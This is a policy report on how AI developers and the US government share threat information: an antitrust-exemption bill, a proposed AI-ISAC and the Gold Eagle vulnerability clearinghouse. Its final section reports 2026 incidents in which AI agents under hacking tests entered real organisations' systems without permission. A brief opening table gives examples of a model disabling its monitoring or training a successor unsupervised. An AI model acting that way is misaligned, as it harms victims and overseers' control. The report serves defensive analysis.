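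| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health | An AI agent shuts down a city's water pumps |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut it down | A model disables the software that monitors it |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes | A model trains a more dangerous successor without supervision |
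| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | A jailbreak unlocks help with weapons |

The bill settles some questions the 2015 Act leaves open. It defines unauthorized access to include systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities", so developers would not need to argue over whether a paying customer had broken into anything. They might still have to argue over who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, so developers accusing them would have to show that the Chinese state directs them or benefits from their work, or that the distillation creates one of the other dangers. The bill would probably not cover an American startup that distilled a rival's model to build a cheaper coding assistant.

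Companies could exchange information and help one another with software, data or staff, as long as they acted in good faith for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the activity could serve other purposes. The bill would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information. Unlike the 2015 Act, it does not expressly forbid exchanging customer lists or competitive plans. The omission makes sense because developers can hardly investigate distillation without discussing customers, but it also lets them share more information that they could misuse.

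A company that receives information would be protected only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. A developer that sent its security team's distillation reports to its sales department, for example, would lose the exemption. In practice, the controls would resemble the Forum's list of permitted uses, but a company that ignored them could also face an antitrust suit.

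A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. This burden discourages abuse, but it also reduces the certainty that the bill's supporters want. Good faith is a question of fact, so a judge often could not dismiss a case before the plaintiff had read the company's internal messages. Cautious lawyers would still worry about that, though the exemption would give them a much better defense at the end of the case.

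The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. Before acting, companies would have to give DOJ's antitrust chief written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. DOJ would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

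The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove that they were acting in good faith and only for security. The court could also stop a well-meant delay if the government showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The government might argue, for instance, that a six-month delay would help a Chinese developer take the lead. A judge would have to weigh the danger of releasing a model against the danger of waiting, and AI researchers disagree about how those dangers compare. A court could not stop a delay that met the bill's conditions just because it raised prices for customers.

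The sponsors' summary makes the bill look a little stricter than it is. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists boycotts among the conduct that the bill would not protect and describes advance notice as a condition for any coordinated action. The bill's text requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI, and its ban on boycotts applies only to information sharing. Six developers that wanted to bar a customer could notify DOJ and describe the exclusion as a limit on the "use" of their models. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements to delay or limit AI.

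Latta's earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate strategies for delaying AI. The July bill goes further by protecting the agreements themselves.

The U.S. Congress lists nine sponsors from both parties for the House version, H.R. 9914, which went to the Judiciary Committee. Neither version appears to have advanced since. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress was still expected in early December to release the final bill within days. A late addition therefore remained possible.

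If the exemption is left out, its sponsors will have to start again in January, when a new Congress begins. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That puts Schiff in the majority but does not guarantee a vote, since some members of both parties have doubts about the exemption.

### The argument over an exemption

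Supporters of the bill argue that company lawyers now block contacts that would benefit the public. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbor, lawyers would be unlikely to let ordinary employees at different developers cooperate much. Just Security says that employees often privately cite legal concerns as a reason for not cooperating, and that small companies have less money for legal reviews. Google and the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center are among the bill's supporters.

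The stronger part of their case is about joint action. Limiting a new model to trusted partners does little against distillation if a rival sells a comparable one to everyone. A developer that wants to give government testers 90 days with a model may give them only 30 if its competitors give 30. Each might accept a longer delay if the others did too. Guidance on sharing indicators would not solve either problem.

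Officials suspected that the leading companies' real motive was to keep newcomers out. Ferguson told an audience in September 2026 that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

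Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a standards association to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code, arguing that plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a plastic conduit maker could recover damages. Large AI developers could similarly exclude smaller ones by agreeing on tests that only large developers can afford, even if every test addressed a real danger.

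Like Ferguson, Woodward considered existing law adequate, but he was more welcoming and promised that anyone at a frontier developer who brought DOJ a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting gives no legal protection by itself, though it could lead to a business review letter.

Two Biden administration officials reached similar conclusions. Lina Khan, who had led the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Antitrust Division, thought that companies could make their products safe without coordinating. He added that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for sharing a warning about an intruder, but it doesn't address a developer's fear of losing customers if it alone delays a release.

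The companies' requests have also varied. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for work on safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. An official who rejects the broad exemption may still accept the narrow waiver.

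The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption for such agreements but welcomed guidance. One preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Another feared that if officials accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would accept other social goals too, and thought the *Professional Engineers* case might already forbid the safety justification. The Chamber did not ask about sharing threat indicators, which would probably have worried the experts less.

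Guidance on sharing account records and jailbreaks would be a sensible first step. DOJ and the FTC could issue it without Congress and revise it as the technology changed. It would not bind private plaintiffs or state officials, although courts might find it persuasive, as the Mondaq analysis notes. Congress could then add a short exemption for sharing alone and debate joint delays separately. The July bill puts both in one section, so legislators who object to joint delays may also block protection for ordinary warnings.

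### Europe and Britain

A US exemption would not protect developers abroad. EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so exchanging information can be enough to break it, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in connection with pricing software. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share and restricts competition no more than necessary, but they have to judge this themselves and risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they are wrong. British law is similar. In February 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider, so using an intermediary does not protect companies there either. A warning about a hostile server should be as safe to share in Europe as in the United States. A joint delay that affected European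 customers could break EU law even if DOJ had received notice and raised no objection.

### Whether antitrust is the real obstacle

Most of the evidence that antitrust law prevents useful sharing comes from developers and people who want to change the law. It may still be true, since developers' employees know what their lawyers tell them. But no developer has published an example of a specific warning that its lawyers stopped, and neither Just Security nor Felstead cites a lawsuit over sharing threat information.

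Banks began sharing threat information through FS-ISAC in 1999, well before the agencies' 2014 statement and the exemption Congress created in 2015. Sharing apparently changed little when the exemption lapsed in the autumn of 2025. Antitrust law therefore did not prevent established groups from exchanging indicators, although the agencies found in 2014 that it discouraged some companies.

AI developers have also cooperated without a new exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic conducted a joint evaluation in 2025, though of models they had already released. The Forum's agreement also covers information about dangerous capabilities, which is more legally sensitive than server addresses. The members' lawyers approved the agreement, so they evidently don't think the law forbids all discussion of unreleased models. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing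 law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Several other obstacles would survive an exemption:

- **Rivalry.** Developers compete for customers, and Just Security acknowledges that personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.
- **Trade secrets.** A report on how a developer detects distillation may reveal how its systems work, and a contract limits the damage only partly.
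- **Privacy.** The July bill neither protects companies from privacy suits nor tells them to remove personal information before sharing. A customer whose records went to a rival could still sue.
- **Export controls.** US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. Developers employ many foreign researchers, so a detailed warning might need a license.
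- **Liability.** A developer that describes a flaw to its rivals also creates a document that an injured customer could later use in court.

Holland & Knight lists most of these problems as obstacles for companies that want to slow development together, and they also apply to sharing detailed threat reports. Some are easier to remove than others. Agencies could clarify the antitrust and export rules, and a careful contract can address much of the concern about trade secrets, but a statute can't remove a company's reluctance to help its competitor.

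Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to joint decisions about customers and releases, but a much smaller one to exchanging indicators. Discussion of how to detect distillation is mostly technical, so members who avoided even that were more careful than the law seems to require. The *Cement* case also gives developers a reasonable argument for sharing evidence of fraud.

The Forum could test this by asking DOJ for a business review letter that covers only account indicators and detection methods. Even a slow reply would be useful, since the distillation campaigns will probably continue. If DOJ approved the plan and members still shared little, antitrust law would no longer be a convincing explanation.

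## The proposed AI-ISAC and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

With clearer antitrust guidance, AI developers would know what they may share, but most of the companies that need warnings about AI would still have nowhere to get them. The Frontier Model Forum's channel reaches six developers, but not a hospital that runs an AI model or a utility that receives AI-written phishing emails. The US government has announced two projects that could reach more of these companies. It proposed the AI-ISAC in July 2025 but does not appear to have set it up. Gold Eagle, which opened a year later, serves a different purpose as a clearinghouse for software flaws.

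### What the Action Plan asked for

The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to establish the AI-ISAC. DHS was to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the center was meant to help US critical infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence." The recommendation included no deadline or budget.

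"AI-security threat information" could mean information about attacks that use AI, attacks on AI, or both. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to cover both, giving sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware, and vulnerabilities in AI models as examples. It also noted that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. A bank could belong to both FS-ISAC and the AI-ISAC, and would have to decide which one to tell about a phishing campaign that used AI.

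The wording is also vague about AI developers. The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them, so the plan is clearer about who should receive warnings than about who should send them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes resolving this by making AI its own sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Designation would give developers access to a range of federal services and tools, but Executive Order 13691 lets them form a sharing body without it.

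### Two earlier attempts

The plan had a precedent in CISA's January 2025 playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024, in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system. It gives companies checklists of what to send and explains how CISA will handle the information and pass it on. It covers the security of AI systems but not broader questions of AI safety, so it would suit a report on stolen model weights much better than a finding that a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

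The playbook describes how a company can report, but it does not create a membership or bind companies by contract to secrecy. It also depends on CISA, which wrote it and has since lost funding and staff.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had begun a second effort, called AI Incident Sharing, in October 2024. Anyone may report an attack on an AI system or a failure of one. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the reports with a community of contributors. Organizations that submit incidents are considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute and partly addresses free-riding. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of methods for attacking AI systems, which gives its analysts a common vocabulary for describing the reports.

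MITRE's scheme is better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping one in progress. An anonymous account of how someone poisoned a model's training data is still useful months later, but a developer whose model weights are being stolen needs to contact its competitors immediately.

### A memo under review

On February 3, 2026, a little over six months after the Action Plan, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described the AI-ISAC's progress at an industry event in Washington. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through the government, that officials had several options to consider, and that he knew of no launch date.

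Andersen's main worry was that a government center would duplicate the industry's own efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. He also feared that if the government got the design wrong, the industry would later build a separate group. Both concerns are reasonable, because a developer that has to send the same warning to two centers may send it to neither. But the Forum's agreement was almost a year old by then, so the developers already had their own group.

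The AI-ISAC appears to remain a recommendation that officials have discussed but not carried out. Writers were still publishing rival designs for the center in June and July 2026, and by August Andersen had become CISA's acting director without announcing a launch.

A private organization has already taken the name AI-ISAC. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release dated October 22, announced an AI-ISAC headquartered at the International Association of Certified ISAOs in Florida. This center is separate from the DHS-led one proposed in the Action Plan. An organization can call itself an ISAC without a license, so the government could not easily have reserved the name. A security team that gets an email from "the AI-ISAC" will have to check who sent it, and if DHS ever opens its own center, it may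 want a different name.

### Rival designs

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, thinks the government should not build a new one. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and nobody has created an ISAC for either. Existing centers look at all the threats their members face and can rank them. They exchange information through the National Council of ISACs, and each can adapt a warning to its sector. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI-driven threats.

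This argument is strong when criminals use AI against ordinary companies. A bank that receives a convincing fake email needs to know how to block it, and it matters little whether a person or a model wrote it. But the argument does not address attacks on AI systems themselves. Someone who poisons training data or copies model weights is attacking a small group of companies, and analysts at the centers for banks or utilities have no particular reason to know much about either kind of attack. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and government attention.

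The Forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that it also favors existing channels, though these included its own agreement as well as the ISACs. Three other proposals from that summer call for something new. *AI Integrity* (June 2026) argues that the center must include AI developers. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) calls for one professional institution to do the work. Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion center the same month. In US government usage, a fusion center is where staff from several agencies combine their intelligence, often with outside partners.

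The table compares what each design would probably involve. Except for arrangements that already exist, the entries are inferences from the designs, not terms their supporters have set.

| Design | Members | Host | Classified intelligence | Funding | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ISACs | Each sector's current members | Each sector's own center | Channels already in place | Mostly dues | The 2015 Act, for threat indicators |
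| The Forum's agreement | Six developers | The Forum | None through the agreement | Members' fees | A contract, and the Act where it applies |
| A center that includes developers | Developers and infrastructure companies | DHS, or industry with DHS's support | Only for staff with clearances | Dues, federal money or both | The Act, with doubts about jailbreaks and distillation |
| One professional institution | Potentially everyone affected | A new permanent body | Through its own cleared analysts | A steady budget from somewhere | The Act, unless Congress writes a new law |
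| Fusion center | Agencies, with companies as partners | Government | The easiest access of the five | Federal money | The Act, if companies use the process that DHS runs |

*AI Integrity* is right about membership. Only developers can see certain evidence, such as the accounts a criminal uses and the prompts he writes. A center without developers would mostly collect reports from victims. Infrastructure companies would contribute less useful information, but there are thousands of them, and they have to act when criminals use a model to attack water pumps or payment systems.

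The two groups do not have to share information in the same forum, though. Developers will not discuss a working jailbreak with thousands of companies, just as the largest banks would not tell all of FS-ISAC what they told one another. A small core of developers could exchange the sensitive details, and the center's analysts could write a version without them for the existing ISACs to distribute. A utility would then learn that attackers are using a model to scan a certain type of controller, but not which prompt got the model to help. This would answer most of IT-ISAC's objection, because the new center would not recruit banks and utilities away from their existing ISACs.

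Choosing a host is harder. The Action Plan picked DHS, and within DHS the work would naturally fall to CISA, which already runs the government's sharing programs. But CISA's position has weakened. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussion of the new task force has left CISA out, and that experts think the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. Andersen said in February that officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. If government led, developers would want the same separation that utilities have at the E-ISAC between the analysts who read reports and any officials who can punish the sender.

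A fusion center would have the best access to classified intelligence. Somewhat like CRISP, it could let a cleared analyst check a developer's logs against intelligence that the developer never sees. That would be valuable against a foreign service trying to steal model weights. But AI developers employ many foreign researchers who can't get US clearances, so the people who best understand a model may be unable to attend a briefing about it. Companies would also be least comfortable admitting mistakes to a fusion center, because several agencies would hear about them at once.

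Money should be a smaller obstacle than it was for small utilities. A center with 20 analysts at $300,000 each, including overhead, would cost $6 million a year, half of what Automated Indicator Sharing costs. Split among the Forum's six members, that would be $1 million each, which companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could easily pay. But if they paid for everything, they would also control the center, and smaller developers might reasonably suspect that they would get warnings last. Federal money would reduce that risk but could disappear, as it did for the state and local governments' center in 2025.

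Congress would have to change the definitions in the 2015 Act whichever design the government chose. Calling a body an ISAC doesn't make a jailbreak or a distiller's account records a threat indicator under the Act.

### Executive Order 14409

While the AI-ISAC memo was under review, the government became more worried about a different problem. New models, notably Anthropic's Mythos, could find software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Attackers with similar models could find the same flaws, so defenders needed to know which to fix first.

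The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse." The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators could take part voluntarily. The order gave the clearinghouse several tasks:

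- coordinate who scans which software, so that companies don't all search the same code
- discover flaws and confirm that they are real
- decide which flaws need repair first
- coordinate the repairs and the distribution of patches

The order also directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and it had the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, a developer could let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government would choose some of those partners together. The order states that its section on these models does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

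Under this framework, officials could learn about a dangerous hacking ability that developers would otherwise discuss only among themselves. But it covers exchanges between one developer and the government, so other developers would get a warning only if officials passed something on.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, six weeks after the order and 12 days past its deadline. Gold Eagle could use an existing reporting platform. The AI-ISAC had been recommended almost a year before the announcement, but it had no deadline, and officials were still weighing several options for it in February.

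### Who runs Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It receives reports through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center handle the reports.

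Descriptions of Gold Eagle have become more modest since the launch. In July the White House (2026) called it "a new operational model for cyber defense" that would reduce duplicate scanning and deliver information about threats and fixes across government and industry. A month later, CISA described it as software that takes in, validates and deduplicates reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that CISA said it would supplement existing work by companies and researchers, and that VINCE would remain the agency's main tool for handling flaws. The government may still intend to do everything in the order, but CISA's description covers only the early steps.

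### The path of one flaw

Suppose an engineer at a bank uses an AI model to examine a free software library that reads compressed files. The model finds that a specially built file can make the library run an attacker's commands. Thousands of companies use the library, and two volunteers maintain it.

The engineer reports the flaw through VINCE. Anyone may do this, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says the reporter can leave contact details or stay anonymous. Gold Eagle then checks whether the flaw is real. Open-source maintainers have complained of a flood of AI-written reports, and a false one wastes hours of a volunteer's time. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that this concern is "probably a bit outdated," because companies have become much better at separating real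 flaws from nonsense.

The next step, deduplication, may be more useful. For example, five companies might run the same model on the same library and each report 40 flaws, including 30 that all five found and 10 that the others missed. The volunteer maintainers would receive 200 reports about only 80 flaws, and merging the duplicates would spare them 120 reports. The number of companies that independently found a flaw is also a good clue to its urgency, because an attacker with a similar model has probably found the 30 common flaws too.

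Threat feeds overlap so little that customers can rarely check one against another. A clearinghouse that knew how much its reports overlapped could estimate how many flaws remained undiscovered.

If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker privately and giving it time to prepare a fix before the public learns of the flaw. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which predates Gold Eagle, CISA may publish a flaw, even if no patch exists, as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker if the maker doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule.

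That rule pressures slow companies, but it has become more dangerous. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The two volunteers who maintain the compression library may be too busy to answer. Publishing the flaw would then hurt the library's users more than its maintainers.

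Somebody also has to write the patch and get companies to install it. A White House official said a team of industry and government engineers would rank and fix the flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The maker of commercial software can prepare a patch in secret, but an open-source project usually makes the repair in public code, where an attacker can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Power companies and hospitals would benefit from a private warning shortly before the repair becomes public. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to distribute information about flaws without leaks.

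### Flaws found by AI and attacks on AI

Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in software, while an AI-ISAC would deal with attacks, including attacks on AI systems. The table shows how this distinction would apply to several cases if the AI-ISAC covers what the Action Plan's wording suggests.

| Event | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser | Yes | Only if attackers begin to use the flaw |
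| An intruder tries to copy model weights | No | Yes |
| Someone plants harmful material in training data | No | Yes |
| Criminals use a model to write phishing emails | No | Yes |
| A researcher finds a jailbreak | Doubtful | Yes |
| A model finds a flaw in the software that runs a developer's models | Yes | Yes, if other developers use the same software |

It is doubtful that CISA's legal authority, which covers security vulnerabilities, extends to jailbreaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* defines a vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. As with the 2015 Act, it is unclear whether a safeguard that stops a model from giving dangerous advice is a security control. Even if it is, a hospital could not install a patch for a jailbreak, because only the developer can change the model.

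Gold Eagle therefore does not replace the AI-ISAC. A developer could take part in Gold Eagle and still have no government-backed way to warn others about a thief.

### Participants and results

The White House has not said which companies take part. At the launch, it described them only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies." Anthropic has said that it would participate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that developers of open-source AI models were involved, and gave Meta and Nvidia as American examples without saying that either had joined. Most other accounts, including the White House statement, mention open-source software, which is what the compression library's volunteers work on. Reuters may have confused open-source software with open-source AI models.

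The government has also said little about results. At the launch, the White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. Two weeks later, the government had issued no guidance on how companies could take part, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Gold Eagle's value was still unclear in mid-August.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline immediately "or nobody will ever know if this helped." The number of reports would be a poor measure, as it was for Automated Indicator Sharing, where one participant could multiply the total. Better measures would be the share of reports that proved real, the number of distinct flaws and the typical time from report to patch. The government could publish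 these without naming any product that was still vulnerable.

### Can it keep up?

Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checks reports, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, but she doubts it has the staff. She said the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for the analysts a program of this size needs, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The White House has said that Gold Eagle uses the government's existing resources.

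A shortage of analysts would soon cause long delays. If 80 cases arrived each week and the analysts could close 50, the backlog would grow by 30 a week. After ten weeks it would reach 300, and a new case would wait six weeks if the analysts took cases in order. It would be better to take the most serious cases first. Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The analysts would then never get to some of the less serious flaws.

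The government can't make outsiders coordinate their scanning either. Researchers around the world will keep examining whatever code they like and reporting flaws directly to its makers. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's work. Lorenc expects people to turn to Gold Eagle for flaws that need national coordination, but not to go there first.

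The private sector also has its own programs. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, created Akrites with help from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard started Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. Alex Stamos, a security chief at Corridor, said there was "no need for the government to step in," and that if it did, it should rebuild CISA instead of putting the Treasury in charge. Some of these critics run companies that compete with a free government service or lead one of the rival programs. But Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, also questioned why the government needed a separate clearinghouse.

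Before the launch, the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objected that a state-run clearinghouse would encourage groupthink and could let the government see companies' proprietary algorithms and model weights. It preferred decentralized disclosure and praised Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos to find flaws in their own software. A company can report a browser flaw to the clearinghouse without revealing anything about the model that found it, so the worry about weights is more relevant to the framework for early access to covered models, though the order promises confidentiality there.

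Private programs work well for their members, but a small water utility probably belongs to none and may not know that its control system contains the compression library. The government can help because it knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can tell operators what to do when they can't install a patch. Even Lorenc considers this a very important role for it. The existing ISACs could pass such advice to their members, so Gold Eagle would not need to contact every utility in the country directly.

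### What a company risks by reporting

A collection of unpatched flaws is more dangerous if stolen than a collection of threat indicators. An attacker who steals a list of suspicious server addresses learns which of his servers to replace, while one who steals VINCE's open cases gets new ways to break into software that people still use. Moussouris called such a store "a juicy target for adversaries." Gold Eagle can reduce the danger by keeping attack details separate from the general description and deleting them once companies have installed the patch. It can't eliminate the danger, because the software's maker needs those details to write the patch.

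Researchers may also worry that the government will use the flaws they report before anyone fixes them. US agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret for spying or cyberattacks, and officials weigh that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Reports that CISA collects under its disclosure policy do not go through that process, which is important now that the Pentagon and the NSA have a part in the clearinghouse. It is less clear what happens to a flaw that a government team finds during its own scanning, since nobody reported it to CISA. The administration could remove the doubt by promising to tell the product's maker about every flaw that passes through Gold Eagle, whoever found it.

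*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's role as host adds to this concern because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a Treasury bureau. NERC has rules that keep the E-ISAC's reports from its enforcement staff, but the Treasury has not announced a comparable separation for Gold Eagle.

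The risk depends on whose software has the flaw. A bank that reports a problem in the compression library is mainly helping others. If it reports a flaw in its own payment system, it also creates a record of when it learned of it. Customers who lose money because of the flaw six months later will ask why the bank had not fixed it.

Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 Act to reassure such companies. The Act treats a description of a software vulnerability as a threat indicator, and a patch will often count as a defensive measure. Such descriptions contain hardly any personal information, so the duty to remove it is easy to meet. In these respects, the Act fits Gold Eagle much better than it fits the sharing of information about jailbreaks or distillation.

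But the Act's liability protection generally depends on using the DHS process. A company would want written confirmation that reporting through VINCE counts, since a university institute operates that platform for a clearinghouse in the Treasury. The Wiley alert, which Mondaq republished, advises companies unsure of the Act's coverage to look for other protection, for example in the contract terms for participation. Two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, listed those terms among the open questions, along with whether participants would have to commit to patching.

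The Act's short extensions add to the uncertainty. A senior official told The Record in July that without a renewal, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged." Gold Eagle would stay open after a lapse, because CISA's authority to receive vulnerability reports comes from another statute. But companies would lose the Act's protection for new reports, and the most cautious would probably stop sending them.

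Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that the lack of detail about protections could make companies hesitate to report a flaw, especially one that has no fix yet. Reports of unfixed flaws are the ones Gold Eagle most needs. Barney wants Congress to amend the law to protect companies that report their own problems. The Treasury could do part of this sooner by publishing terms covering who may read a report, whether bank supervisors can, and how long the clearinghouse keeps it.

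## The agent breakouts of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself. In most of these cases, a developer or its contractor was testing the agents' hacking skills on invented targets, and the agents went on to attack real ones. These incidents are a harder test of voluntary sharing than distillation is, because each developer had to report harm caused by its own product rather than something done by someone else.

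### Who knew, and when

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or a government heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, though one victim was still out of reach on July 30 | July 30 |
| Google's model, three companies | May | Late July | Google told the companies and the authorities; no dates given | September 18 |
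| OpenAI's agents, Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI's model, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | August 3 | July 28, when the institute noticed | August 4 |
| OpenAI's model, one website | No date given | July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |
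| Meta's model, one company | No date given | No date given | No date given | August 5 |

Most of Anthropic's delay was in detecting the incidents. It discovered the earliest one at least 12 weeks after it happened, then told the victims within three days and the public within six, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

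Google took longer to go public, confirming its three incidents about seven weeks after it learned of them and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's security team had contacted the affected companies. A spokesperson said that Google had also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because its model had stopped by itself. Stopping limited the damage, but the model had already entered the companies' systems.

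The Australian case is the least documented. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. That brief report doesn't say when OpenAI found out or when it told the Australian government.

### One testing firm, four developers

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Anthropic also named Irregular in its disclosure, but described the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies that either could have caught. OpenAI (2026) named the firm in its statement about the website. Google's security chief mentioned only a "training partner", but Irregular confirmed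 to Sabin that the Google incidents involved the same security issues.

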